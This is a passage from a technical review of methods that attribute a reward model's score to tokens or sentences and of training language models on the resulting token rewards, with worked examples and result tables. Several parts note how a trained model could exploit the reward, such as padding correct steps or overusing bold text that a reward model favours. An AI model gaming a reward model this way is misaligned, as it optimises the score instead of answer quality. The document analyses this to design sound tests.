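TracLLM searches for the K most influential passages. It divides the text into somewhat more than K groups and calculates a Shapley value or similar score for each. It then keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats the process until every group is a single passage. The number of evaluations grows with the logarithm of the number of passages.

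On the long documents, a much simpler method did as well in about a hundredth of the time. It gives the language model one passage at a time and checks how probable the answer is. This works because any one copy of the instruction can produce the answer. The method would fail if the answer required two facts from different passages, a case that TracLLM with Shapley values can handle.

TracLLM would need changes before anyone used it on a reward model. It averages only a passage's largest contributions, for example the top 20%, so that less informative orders don't dilute the passage's Shapley value. In the warning example, each of the five mentions comes first in a fifth of all orders and adds 0.5 points there. Each would receive 0.5, for a total of 2.5 instead of 0.97. That makes the copies easy to find, but the values no longer divide up the score. A sentence that lowers the score in most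 orders could also look harmless, because the average would leave out the orders in which it lowers the score most.

The search may also discard two sentences in the same group whose effects cancel out, because if one is worth 1 point and the other −1, the group's total is near zero. Wang and colleagues prove that their search succeeds if the output appears exactly when all the responsible texts are present, or exactly when at least one is, provided K is large enough. The proof doesn't cover reward scores, which can rise or fall by any amount.

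### More steps for integrated gradients

Repetition also makes integrated gradients harder to compute. The politeness term in the toy reward, b + c − bc, can be written as 1 − (1 − b)(1 − c). If any one of k polite phrases earns the 1.5 points, the term becomes

1.5[1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)…(1 − b_k)]

As all the phrases move together from the reference to the real text, the score rises early and then levels off. With k = 10 phrases, it gains 90% of the bonus in about the first fifth of the path. Evenly spaced steps therefore put few points where the gradient is large, and the sum misses roughly a fraction k/(2m) of the bonus, where m is the number of steps.

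| Polite phrases | Bonus missed with 20 steps | Bonus missed with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 5% |

Evaluating the gradient at the middle of each step instead of the end reduces the 23% error to about 1% without extra computation. A long response without such repetition may not need more steps than a short one, so the completeness check is a better guide to the number of steps than the token count. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) used 20 steps to attribute text generated by language models, which would be too few for the ten-phrase example if the gradient were evaluated at the end of each step.

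### The cost of each unit

The choice of unit largely determines the cost of a removal method. Consider an 800-token response with 40 sentences of 20 tokens each.

| Method | Passes in addition to the original scoring |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out by token | 800 forward |
| Leave-one-out by sentence | 40 forward |
| Gradient | 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | About 20 forward and 20 backward |
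| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | About 100 forward and 100 backward |

A backward pass that computes gradients only for the embeddings takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass, though more memory. Removing each sentence once therefore takes about as much computation as 20 steps of integrated gradients, and it measures real score differences. Doubling the length of a response roughly quadruples the computation for leave-one-out, because it requires twice as many passes, each over about twice as much text.

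*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts for leave-one-out on long prompts. Together, they made attribution for a 70-billion-parameter language model more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, and approximated its results better than earlier methods did. The target was the log-probability of an answer the model had generated from supplied documents. The method can be adapted to reward models by replacing that log-probability with r(x, y) and the document passages with sentences of the response, but some shortcuts transfer better than others.

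Caching should transfer directly to left-to-right reward models. Removing a sentence doesn't change the keys and values for earlier tokens, so the software can reuse them. Liu and colleagues expected this to halve the computation, and measured a speedup of about 1.6 times. The saving could be larger for a reward model with a long prompt, since the prompt comes first and never changes. With a 200-token prompt, removing each of the 40 sentences in turn means processing 39,200 tokens without a cache and about 15,600 with one, or 2.5 times fewer. Caching also changed the attributions slightly through rounding, which is a drawback if the effects are only a few thousandths of a point.

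Another shortcut is to remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the most influential paragraphs. If the 40 sentences form eight equal paragraphs and the two with the largest effects are examined further, this takes 8 + 10 = 18 removals instead of 40. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. But a paragraph in a chatbot response may contain three versions of one warning, each with a leave-one-out value near zero even though the whole paragraph matters. The search would then select the right paragraph but find no influential sentence in it. The method also removes the unselected paragraphs before testing sentences, which could change a reward model's score for reasons such as length. Keeping the full response during the sentence tests would avoid that.

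Attributions from a small model can also substitute for those from a large one. The 70-billion-parameter model's attributions had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter relative and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter one. These models share a training objective and much of their training data. Reward models can differ more, and the contrastive edits produced quite different attribute rankings for three small ones. An auditor might still use a small reward model to choose which sentences to test, provided they measure the sentences' effects on the large one.

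### Adding up tokens within a span

Gradient and attention methods give values for tokens, which must be combined into sentence values. Summing and averaging can rank sentences differently. Suppose a 40-token sentence has attributions of 0.01 per token and a 5-token sentence has 0.05 per token. The long sentence ranks higher by sum (0.40 to 0.25), but the short one ranks higher by average (0.05 to 0.01).

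Noise also tends to give long sentences the largest sums and short sentences the largest averages, even when none of the sentences affects the score. If each token's error is independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, the error in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.04 for a 4-token sentence and 0.16 for a 64-token sentence. For the average, the standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.0025. Sums preserve completeness, so they show how many points a sentence accounts for, while averages are more useful for finding a short phrase with an unusually strong effect. Reporting each sentence's token count beside its sum lets readers calculate the average as well.

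For most of their methods, Walker and Ewetz score a sentence by averaging the attributions of its tokens, but for the removal method they replace the whole sentence at once. They test faithfulness by removing whole sentences in order of attribution and recording how quickly the probability of the original output falls. On one question-answering dataset with Llama 3 8B, integrated gradients scored 0.474 and sentence removal 0.341, where lower is better. Averaging may explain part of that gap, because it undervalues long sentences in a test that removes them whole.

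Their main contribution, CAGE, is a graph of how each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on earlier generated sentences. Suppose an answer depends 30% on prompt sentence 1 and 70% on a generated sentence that depends entirely on prompt sentence 2. CAGE follows the links back and credits the two prompt sentences with 30% and 70%. The usual method ignores the generated sentence and gives prompt sentence 1 all the credit. In the deletion tests, CAGE improved on the usual method in every comparison, by 16% on average for mathematics problems.

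A scalar reward model generates no intermediate text, so its graph would contain only direct links from the response to the score. CAGE then gives the same result as ordinary attribution, and only the method of combining tokens carries over to reward models. CAGE also sets negative attributions to zero, because negative links made its totals change sign and grow uncontrollably. A reward model's map doesn't need that step, which would remove every sentence that lowers the score.

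The choice of boundaries between spans also affects the explanation. "This medicine is safe for most adults. The exception is during pregnancy" gives one piece of advice in two sentences. Removing the second sentence makes the advice dangerous, and removing the first leaves an exception without the rule it modifies. Each sentence may therefore appear to account for most of the score, as with the toy reward given only when two courtesies appeared together. Splitting at line breaks, as Walker and Ewetz do before dividing text into sentences, also separates a heading from its paragraph and each list item from the others.

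Fixed-length passages can split a sentence. A 20-word instruction inserted at random has about a one-in-five chance of straddling a boundary between 100-word passages. That may be why TracLLM's recall on the long documents, 0.77 to 0.84, was lower than its precision, since Wang and colleagues counted every passage that contained any part of an instruction. An auditor can shift the boundaries and repeat the test, or remove neighbouring sentences in pairs, which takes 39 more passes for 40 sentences. If the effect of removing a pair is very different from the sum of the effects of removing each sentence alone, the two sentences belong in one span.

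### Length, format and tone

Better boundaries don't help when a feature belongs to the whole response. Suppose a reward model adds 0.003 points per token regardless of content, so an 800-token response gains 2.4 points. Deleting any 20-token sentence then lowers the score by 0.06 through length alone, and the map shows a small credit for length everywhere. A vague sentence of that length whose content lowers the score by 0.04 still appears to help by 0.02. These values correctly predict what deletion does, but a reader could easily conclude that every sentence says something useful.

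If the method instead replaces words with null tokens that count toward length in the reward model, no word receives this credit. Two maps of the same response can therefore differ by 2.4 points in total because the methods remove text differently.

A small amount of credit for every sentence could also mean that every sentence is good. The following edits distinguish a reward for length from a reward for content.

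| Edit | If the model rewards length | If the model rewards content |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a sentence | Score falls in proportion to the tokens removed | Score falls by an amount that depends on what the sentence said |
| Replace it with a neutral sentence of equal length | Score hardly changes | Score falls |
| Add irrelevant sentences | Score rises | Score stays the same or falls |
| Express the same content in fewer words | Score falls | Score hardly changes |

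Deletion alone is the weakest of these tests because longer sentences usually contain more information as well as more tokens. A real reward model may reward both, and the replacement and the added text then estimate the two effects separately.

Another way to control for length is to compare only responses of similar length. *reWordBench* (2025) trained reward models to be more consistent and used a language model to judge the responses they helped to produce. To check that the judge wasn't simply choosing longer responses, it repeated the comparison on pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The judge preferred the responses produced with the new reward models over those produced with ordinary ones in 58%, 57% and 52% of these comparisons. Each figure came from only 100 to 250 pairs, so the 52% is indistinguishable from chance.

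The effect of format on the score often depends on a threshold. If a reward model gives 1 point to any response with at least three bullet points, leave-one-out assigns 0 points to each item in a list of five. In a list of three, it assigns 1 point to each item, or 3 points in total. Rewriting either list as a paragraph with the same words lowers the score by 1 point, which is the correct effect of the format.

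Tone is harder to isolate because it depends on choices throughout the text, including verbs, hedges and sentence length. Adding hedges to one confident sentence out of 40 may make the response inconsistent rather than cautious. A more informative test is to rewrite a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of the sentences, and plot the score at each stage. If the score falls steadily, it is reasonable to divide the effect among the sentences, but a sudden fall would mean that the reward model responds to the overall impression and no list of sentence values can describe the effect well.

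### Reward models on long responses

Existing results by response length measure reward models' accuracy, not the faithfulness of attributions. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) generated responses of eight lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a factual error or harmful text into one copy of each response and a correct or harmless counterpart at the same place in another. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model ranked pairs of long responses about as accurately as pairs of short ones, whereas GPT-4o generally became less accurate as length increased.

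Accuracy can stay steady even if an error's effect on the score shrinks. The two copies differ only in the inserted text, so even a tiny margin ranks them correctly if it has the right sign and survives rounding. In BF16, nearly identical texts can get the same score, although Huang and colleagues state that scalar reward models always give different responses different scores. The number of errors per pair also affects how to read the result. The paper sets the number of insertions at one per 1,000 tokens, which could mean eight errors in the longest texts. But the total of 7,200 pairs suggests one error per pair, tried at each position in turn, since two kinds of error and 100 prompts would give 2 × 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 7,200.

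The Skywork model was more accurate when the error came near the end, which fits Zang's finding that reward models attend heavily to late tokens. An early sentence may therefore receive a small attribution because of its position rather than its content. Moving the sentence, where the text allows it, would show whether position is the cause.

A reward model could also gain accuracy on the main benchmark simply by favouring longer responses. The preferred responses average 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741, and among the question-answering examples the preferred responses are 44% longer. Longer answers may well be better on those examples, as the paper argues. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) reports results for short, medium and long responses separately. Its method beat the alternatives in all three groups and had its largest advantage over prompted judges on long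 responses.

No published study appears to have measured how the faithfulness of token attributions on a reward model changes with response length. The pairs with inserted errors would suit such a test, because the location of the error is known and the rest of the text is the same in both copies. For each length, one could check how often the inserted passage receives the lowest attribution of any span, and compare its attribution with the actual difference between the two copies' scores.

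## What training on attributed token rewards shows

Researchers who attribute a reward model's score to tokens rarely test the attributions with edits. More often, they use them to train a language model and judge them by how much it improves. In ordinary training with a reward model, the language model receives one score for a whole response, with little guidance on which of several hundred tokens to change. Attributions turn that score into a reward for each token. Better training can't replace edits as a check on whether attributions are faithful, because token rewards can help or harm training for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

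### Why any shares preserve the best policy

Let a_t be token t's share of the score, with the shares of a response summing to 1, and let each token receive the reward a_t · r(x, y). The total for the response is

Σ a_t · r(x, y) = r(x, y)

A policy is the rule by which a language model picks its next token, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Every complete response keeps its total, so every policy keeps its expected total and the best one remains the best. If the token rewards are added to the final score instead of replacing it, every total doubles and the order doesn't change. However, doubling halves the relative weight of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so in practice the penalty needs doubling too. The argument also assumes that later rewards aren't discounted. If they were, responses with more of their credit on early tokens would gain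 an advantage.

The best policy stays the same however the reward is divided among the tokens, whether equally, at random or all to the first token. Koo and colleagues say this invariance keeps their reward shaping faithful to the original reward model, but this faithfulness concerns the goal of training, not the credit for any one token.

Even accurate attributions can break the guarantee. In the toy reward r = 2a + 1.5(b + c − bc), a correct answer scores 3.5 with either one courtesy or two. Its leave-one-out values add up to 3.5 with one courtesy but only 2 with both. These values are exact score differences, yet a language model trained on them would learn to use one courtesy and avoid the second, although the second doesn't change the reward. Integrated gradients can also change the goal, because they leave out any length preference that the reward model also applies to the blank reference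 text.

### The potential-based proof

Chan and colleagues based their 2024 guarantee for attention shares on an older theorem about potential-based shaping. A potential Φ assigns a value to every text, finished or not. Each new token earns an extra reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the text before the token is added and s′ is the text after. When these rewards are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving Φ(finished text) − Φ(prompt). If every finished text has the same potential, this total depends only on the prompt, so it can't affect which policy is best.

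Their potential is the response's final score multiplied by the combined share of the tokens written so far. For a finished text it equals r(x, y), which varies between responses, so the extra rewards add a second copy of the score instead of a constant. The total reward is then 2r, which has the same best policy as r, as in the simpler argument.

This potential also depends on how the text ends. "The film was" might have a potential of 1.2 before one ending and −0.4 before another. Chan and colleagues assume that the unfinished text determines the ending, which is true if the language model always picks its most likely token, and suggest averaging over endings when it samples. The rewards in training, however, use the score and attention of the one ending the model sampled.

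That matters because PPO, the training algorithm they used, credits a token only with the rewards from that token onwards. Ignoring earlier rewards is normally safe, since nothing written later can change them. Attention shares are computed from the finished response, so here the ending does change them. Suppose the same opening has two possible endings:

| | Score of the whole response | Share of the ending's tokens | Reward credited to the ending |
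|---|---|---|---|
| Ending A | 3 | 10% | 0.3 |
| Ending B | 2 | 40% | 0.8 |

Ending A has the higher total, but PPO would push the language model towards ending B. Splitting the score equally across tokens has a similar flaw, because if two endings lead to the same positive score, the longer one holds more of the tokens and so receives more of the reward. The guarantee therefore applies to the goal that the token rewards define, but common algorithms don't optimise exactly that goal.

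Prefix differences, which the RED method uses, avoid this problem. The score of a prefix depends only on the text so far, so later tokens can't alter earlier rewards, and the theorem applies. However, prefix differences credit whichever courtesy comes first.

### A rule whose totals change

The method in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, called P2T, falls outside the invariance argument altogether. It gives token i in a reasoning step with process reward R the reward

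R + η · w_i · R

where w_i is the token's share of the absolute attributions in the step and η sets the strength of the redistribution. Over a step of n tokens, the rewards sum to R(n + η). With R = 0.8 and the default η = 0.5, a 20-token step earns 16.4 in total and a 100-token step 80.4. Under these totals, a language model could gain by padding its correct steps. If the software averages over tokens, as many training programs do, the averages are 0.82 and 0.804, a slight preference for short steps.

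P2T adds its token rewards to the advantage from GRPO, another common algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and gives every token of a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a solution has an advantage of −0.5 because its final answer is wrong. Each token in a step with R = 0.8 still has an advantage of at least +0.3 after the addition, so training makes that step more likely. This may well be useful, but P2T changes the goal of training as well as how credit is divided, and an improvement could come from either change.

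### Results with attention and Shapley shares

Chan and colleagues compared attributed shares of the reward with equal shares and with a single final reward. Cao and colleagues, who introduced SCAR, made the same comparisons. The table gives average reward scores, which Chan and colleagues calculated over the course of training and Cao and colleagues calculated from responses to test prompts after training.

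| Task | Study | Single final reward | Equal shares | Attributed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Chan and colleagues | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 (attention) |
| Film reviews | Cao and colleagues | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 (Shapley) |
| Summaries | Chan and colleagues | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 (attention) |
| Summaries | Cao and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 (Shapley) |
| Chatbot answers | Chan and colleagues | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 (attention) |
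| Chatbot answers | Cao and colleagues | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 (Shapley) |

Attributed shares did best in all six rows, but attribution was not always the reason. In the 2024 chatbot experiment, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model, attention shares gained 0.77 points over the single final reward and equal shares gained 0.66, so most of the benefit came from spreading the reward across tokens rather than from using attention to divide it. Chan and colleagues also varied the length of the film reviews from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. Training with a single final reward became unstable at the longer lengths, but every method that rewarded each token stayed stable, including equal shares. On summaries, the differences are within the confidence intervals.

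The equal-shares column shows how much such results can vary. In one paper, equal shares did worse than the single final reward on film reviews and better on chatbot answers. The other paper found the reverse, although Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' software for both tasks. The effect of equal shares differs between the papers by about 1.5 points on film reviews and 1.4 on chatbot answers. SCAR's lead over equal shares is 1.54 points on film reviews and 1.14 on chatbot answers, so only its 2.67-point lead on summaries is clearly larger than this discrepancy.

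SCAR's gain over the single final reward was 2.41 points on film reviews, 2.75 on summaries and 0.38 on chatbot answers. Responses get roughly longer across these three tasks, and SCAR uses larger units for longer text, so coarser credit may explain the small gain on chatbot answers. The tasks also differ in their models and reward scales, so length may not be the cause. Language-model judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those from the single final reward in 61.2% of pairs and to those from attention shares in 60.3%. For chatbot answers, the figures were 56.3% and 54.9%.

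Koo and colleagues compared attention with two removal-based methods, SHAP and LIME, on two datasets. For HH-RLHF, they trained a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. For UltraFeedback, a set of AI-judged preferences, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model. The win rate is the share of instructions in the standard AlpacaEval set on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, corrected for answer length.

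| Reward given in training | HH-RLHF win rate | HH-RLHF reward score | UltraFeedback win rate | UltraFeedback reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single final reward | 48.7% | 5.94 | 57.64% | 4.35 |
| Attention | 51.4% | 6.24 | 61.40% | 4.42 |
| SHAP | 53.95% | 5.91 | 53.81% | 4.46 |
| LIME | 54.36% | 5.86 | 59.20% | 4.46 |

The columns rank the methods differently. The first seems to favor removal methods over attention, but attention ranks first and LIME last by HH-RLHF reward score, and SHAP does worse than no attribution by UltraFeedback win rate. The gap between SHAP and LIME in the first column is too small to interpret, since Chan and colleagues reported an uncertainty of ±1.62 points for their own AlpacaEval win rate.

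Koo and colleagues interpret higher win rates without improved reward scores on HH-RLHF as a sign that SHAP and LIME avoid overfitting to the reward model. If that is right, the shares helped by making the language model fit the reward model's preferences less closely. That would be useful in practice, but it is odd evidence that the shares captured those preferences. The language model also learned from softmax shares, not from the original SHAP and LIME values.

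### When dropping the sign helps

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* has more informative comparisons. Its runs used GRPO, with the same mathematics model and benchmarks as the null-token experiment.

| Reward given in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.3% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 48.0% |
| Plus each step's process reward, equal for all its tokens | 50.6% |
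| Plus signed token shares | 52.6% |
| Plus token shares by magnitude | 53.8% |

Of the 5.8-point gain over answer correctness, 2.6 points came with the process reward model's scores and 3.2 with the token shares. The 3.2 points are the relevant figure for token attribution, because the process reward model gives the language model new information however its scores are divided. The paper also reports that P2T beat GRPO in all 40 pairings of a model setting and a benchmark, but those comparisons combine the two sources of gain, as do its tests of other process reward models. With one from Skywork, P2T reached 50.0%, above answer correctness alone but below the 50.6% reached with the default process reward model and no token shares.

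Increasing η from 0.25 to 1.0 quadrupled the bonuses, but accuracy stayed between 53.2% and 53.8%. The average bonus in a long step is tiny, so if the 3.2-point gain is real, it probably comes from a few tokens with large shares. Shuffling the shares within each step would show whether the gain depends on which tokens get the large shares.

The signed version replaces the bonus with η · sign(A_i) · w_i · |R|, where A_i is the token's attribution. Suppose a step has R = 0.8 and two tokens with attributions of 0.2 and −0.2. Under the magnitude version, both tokens receive 1.0. Under the signed version, the first receives 1.0 and the second 0.6. Training with the magnitude version produced the better model, even though it gives a bonus to a token that lowered the score.

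The paper suggests that positive and negative bonuses don't balance within a step, which would shift the step's average reward. Errors in the gradient estimate are another possibility, because a wrong sign turns a bonus into a penalty, while a wrong size only changes the amount. The sign may also be based on a comparison that isn't relevant to training, since it shows whether a token scored better than padding would have in its place, and a language model never has to choose between a word and padding.

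If the signs are mostly right, the more faithful map produced the worse model, and ranking the two maps by training results puts them in the wrong order. If the signs are mostly wrong, the method fails to tell helpful words from harmful ones, which is what an auditor most needs from it. The 53.8% would look equally good either way. The 1.2-point gap is also uncertain, because the table gives one figure for each version and no spread across training runs.

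### Gradients from a judge

Zhang and colleagues tested Grad2Reward on open-ended questions and graded the results with a stronger model than the training judge. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Grad2Reward scored 3.8 points higher than with RuscaRL, the stronger of two methods that reward only the whole response. On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, it scored 55.0, compared with 53.9 for RuscaRL. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Grad2Reward scored 68.9 on ResearchQA, compared with 67.0 for RuscaRL and 65.9 for ordinary GRPO.

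Neither comparison method uses token rewards, so these leads don't show how much comes from attribution and how much from spreading the reward across tokens. Grad2Reward also changes GRPO by giving each token the sum of the rewards from that point on, minus the average of these sums over all positions in all the responses to the prompt. Suppose two responses of equal length earn 1 and 0, and each reward is split equally among the tokens. The remaining reward falls from 1 to nearly 0 along the good response and averages about 0.25 over both. The last quarter of the good response is therefore below average, and training makes those tokens less likely. Splitting the reward differently changes which tokens fall below average, so it could improve or damage training even if the new split is no more or less faithful.

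### Importance and the gain from a likelier token

Hu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) that a token's importance to the score is the wrong quantity for training. GRPO changes a token's probability rather than adding or removing the token. Because probabilities sum to 1, the total probability of the alternatives changes in the opposite direction. The value of the change therefore depends on what the language model would otherwise have written.

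Their method, DATC, takes the reward model's gradient at a position and multiplies it by the embedding of each candidate token b. The product v(b) is a first-order estimate of how well b would score there. Let p(b) be the language model's probability for b, and let C(b) be v(b) minus the probability-weighted average of v over all candidates. The credit for the token a that the model actually wrote is

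d = [p(a)C(a) − Σ p(b)²C(b)] / σ

where the sum runs over all candidates and σ is the scale that GRPO uses to standardise rewards. The second term accounts for the changes in all the candidates' probabilities when the model raises its internal score for a.

Suppose the language model wrote "good", its only alternative was "excellent", and each had a probability of 50%. Let v be 2 for "good", 3 for "excellent" and 0 for padding, with σ = 1. A null-token attribution gives "good" 2 points, but its credit is −0.25, because making "good" more likely takes probability away from "excellent", which has a higher value. If "good" had a probability of 99%, its attribution would still be 2, but its credit would be about −0.0002, because there is almost no probability left to shift. The attribution depends only on the reward model, while this credit also depends on the language model, so a perfectly faithful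 attribution map could still be a poor training signal.

DATC converts the credits into positive weights that average 1 over a response and lie between 0.25 and 4 in the main experiments. The weights multiply GRPO's advantage and are largest where the planned change should raise the reward most. Hu and colleagues prove that this weighting increases the estimated reward at least as much as equal weights do, but only to first order and only if the probabilities at each position can change independently, whereas all positions in a real network share the same parameters.

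They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, after light fine-tuning, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. This reward model has a scalar head trained on preferences, which P2T's own experiments didn't test. The win rates are against fixed reference answers, so they aren't comparable with Koo and colleagues' figures. Arena-Hard consists of difficult requests from real users.

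| Method | Reward score | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (equal weights) | 10.87 | 37.39% | 28.49% |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.40% | 29.68% |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.21% | 22.30% |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.57% | 39.31% |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 10.73 | 32.62% | 26.99% |
| DATC without direction | −4.02 | 1.53% | 1.23% |

P2T did about as well as equal weights, so the gain reported in its paper did not appear in this setting. RED did much worse, although it has the strongest invariance guarantee. Neither result shows that the attributions were unfaithful, because under Hu and colleagues' argument, even faithful attributions may not help. RED's result may also depend on how its prefix rewards were combined with GRPO.

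The shuffled version randomly reassigned each response's weights among its tokens. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 17 points below DATC's and nearly 5 below that of equal weights. Uneven weights alone did not help, so DATC's gain depended on which tokens received which weights. Shuffling is the best control in any of these experiments, though DATC's lead over GRPO is not always so large. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3, DATC's AlpacaEval win rate was 73.66% and GRPO's was 72.80%, a gap smaller than DATC's standard deviation of 1.59 points over three runs.

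In the last row, each token's credit is only the combined size of the reward direction and the update direction, whether or not they agree. Removing direction from DATC has a different effect from dropping the sign in P2T, so the collapse does not necessarily contradict P2T's finding that dropping the sign helps. P2T's magnitude rule gives influential tokens a larger reward in good steps and a larger penalty in bad ones. DATC without direction gives tokens with more credit stronger reinforcement in good responses and weaker suppression in bad ones. Credit tends to be larger for tokens to which the model assigned low probability, so training may have pushed it towards improbable text.

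### Controls that would make training informative

If a model trains better with attributed token rewards than with a single final reward, this shows only that some part of the method helped. Comparisons that destroy one property of the tokens' reward shares while preserving another can narrow down which part.

| Replacement for the real shares | What it preserves | What an advantage for the real shares would show |
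|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | A reward at every token | Uneven credit helps |
| Shares shuffled within each response | The set of shares | It matters which token gets which share |
| The average share at each relative position | Any tendency to favour early or late tokens | The content of the response matters |
| Shares from another model reading the same text | Realistic shares for those words | The credit is specific to this reward model |

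The position control matters because attention shares can concentrate at the end of a response, close to where a single final reward would go. Chan and colleagues ran a version of the last control on film reviews, using attention from the language model being trained instead of from the reward model. This did slightly better than equal shares and about as well as the single final reward, but worse than the reward model's attention. The reward model's attention therefore seems to have contained some useful information of its own.

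Shares could pass all four controls without being faithful. DATC's weights might do so because they also use the language model's probabilities. A more direct test would corrupt one set of attributions by degrees, for example by shuffling 25%, 50% and 75% of the shares. At each level, the tester would measure how much the score changes when the top spans are edited, and the result of training. If both measures fell together for several attribution methods, training results could serve as a rough substitute for edits in that setting.

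A training run that tests whether attributions are faithful should be judged by the reward model's score, not by the quality of the answers. If the reward model favours bold text, faithful token rewards should teach the language model to overuse bold text sooner than shuffled rewards would. The language model's score would rise while its answers got worse, so a judge of answer quality would rate the faithful attributions below the shuffled ones.
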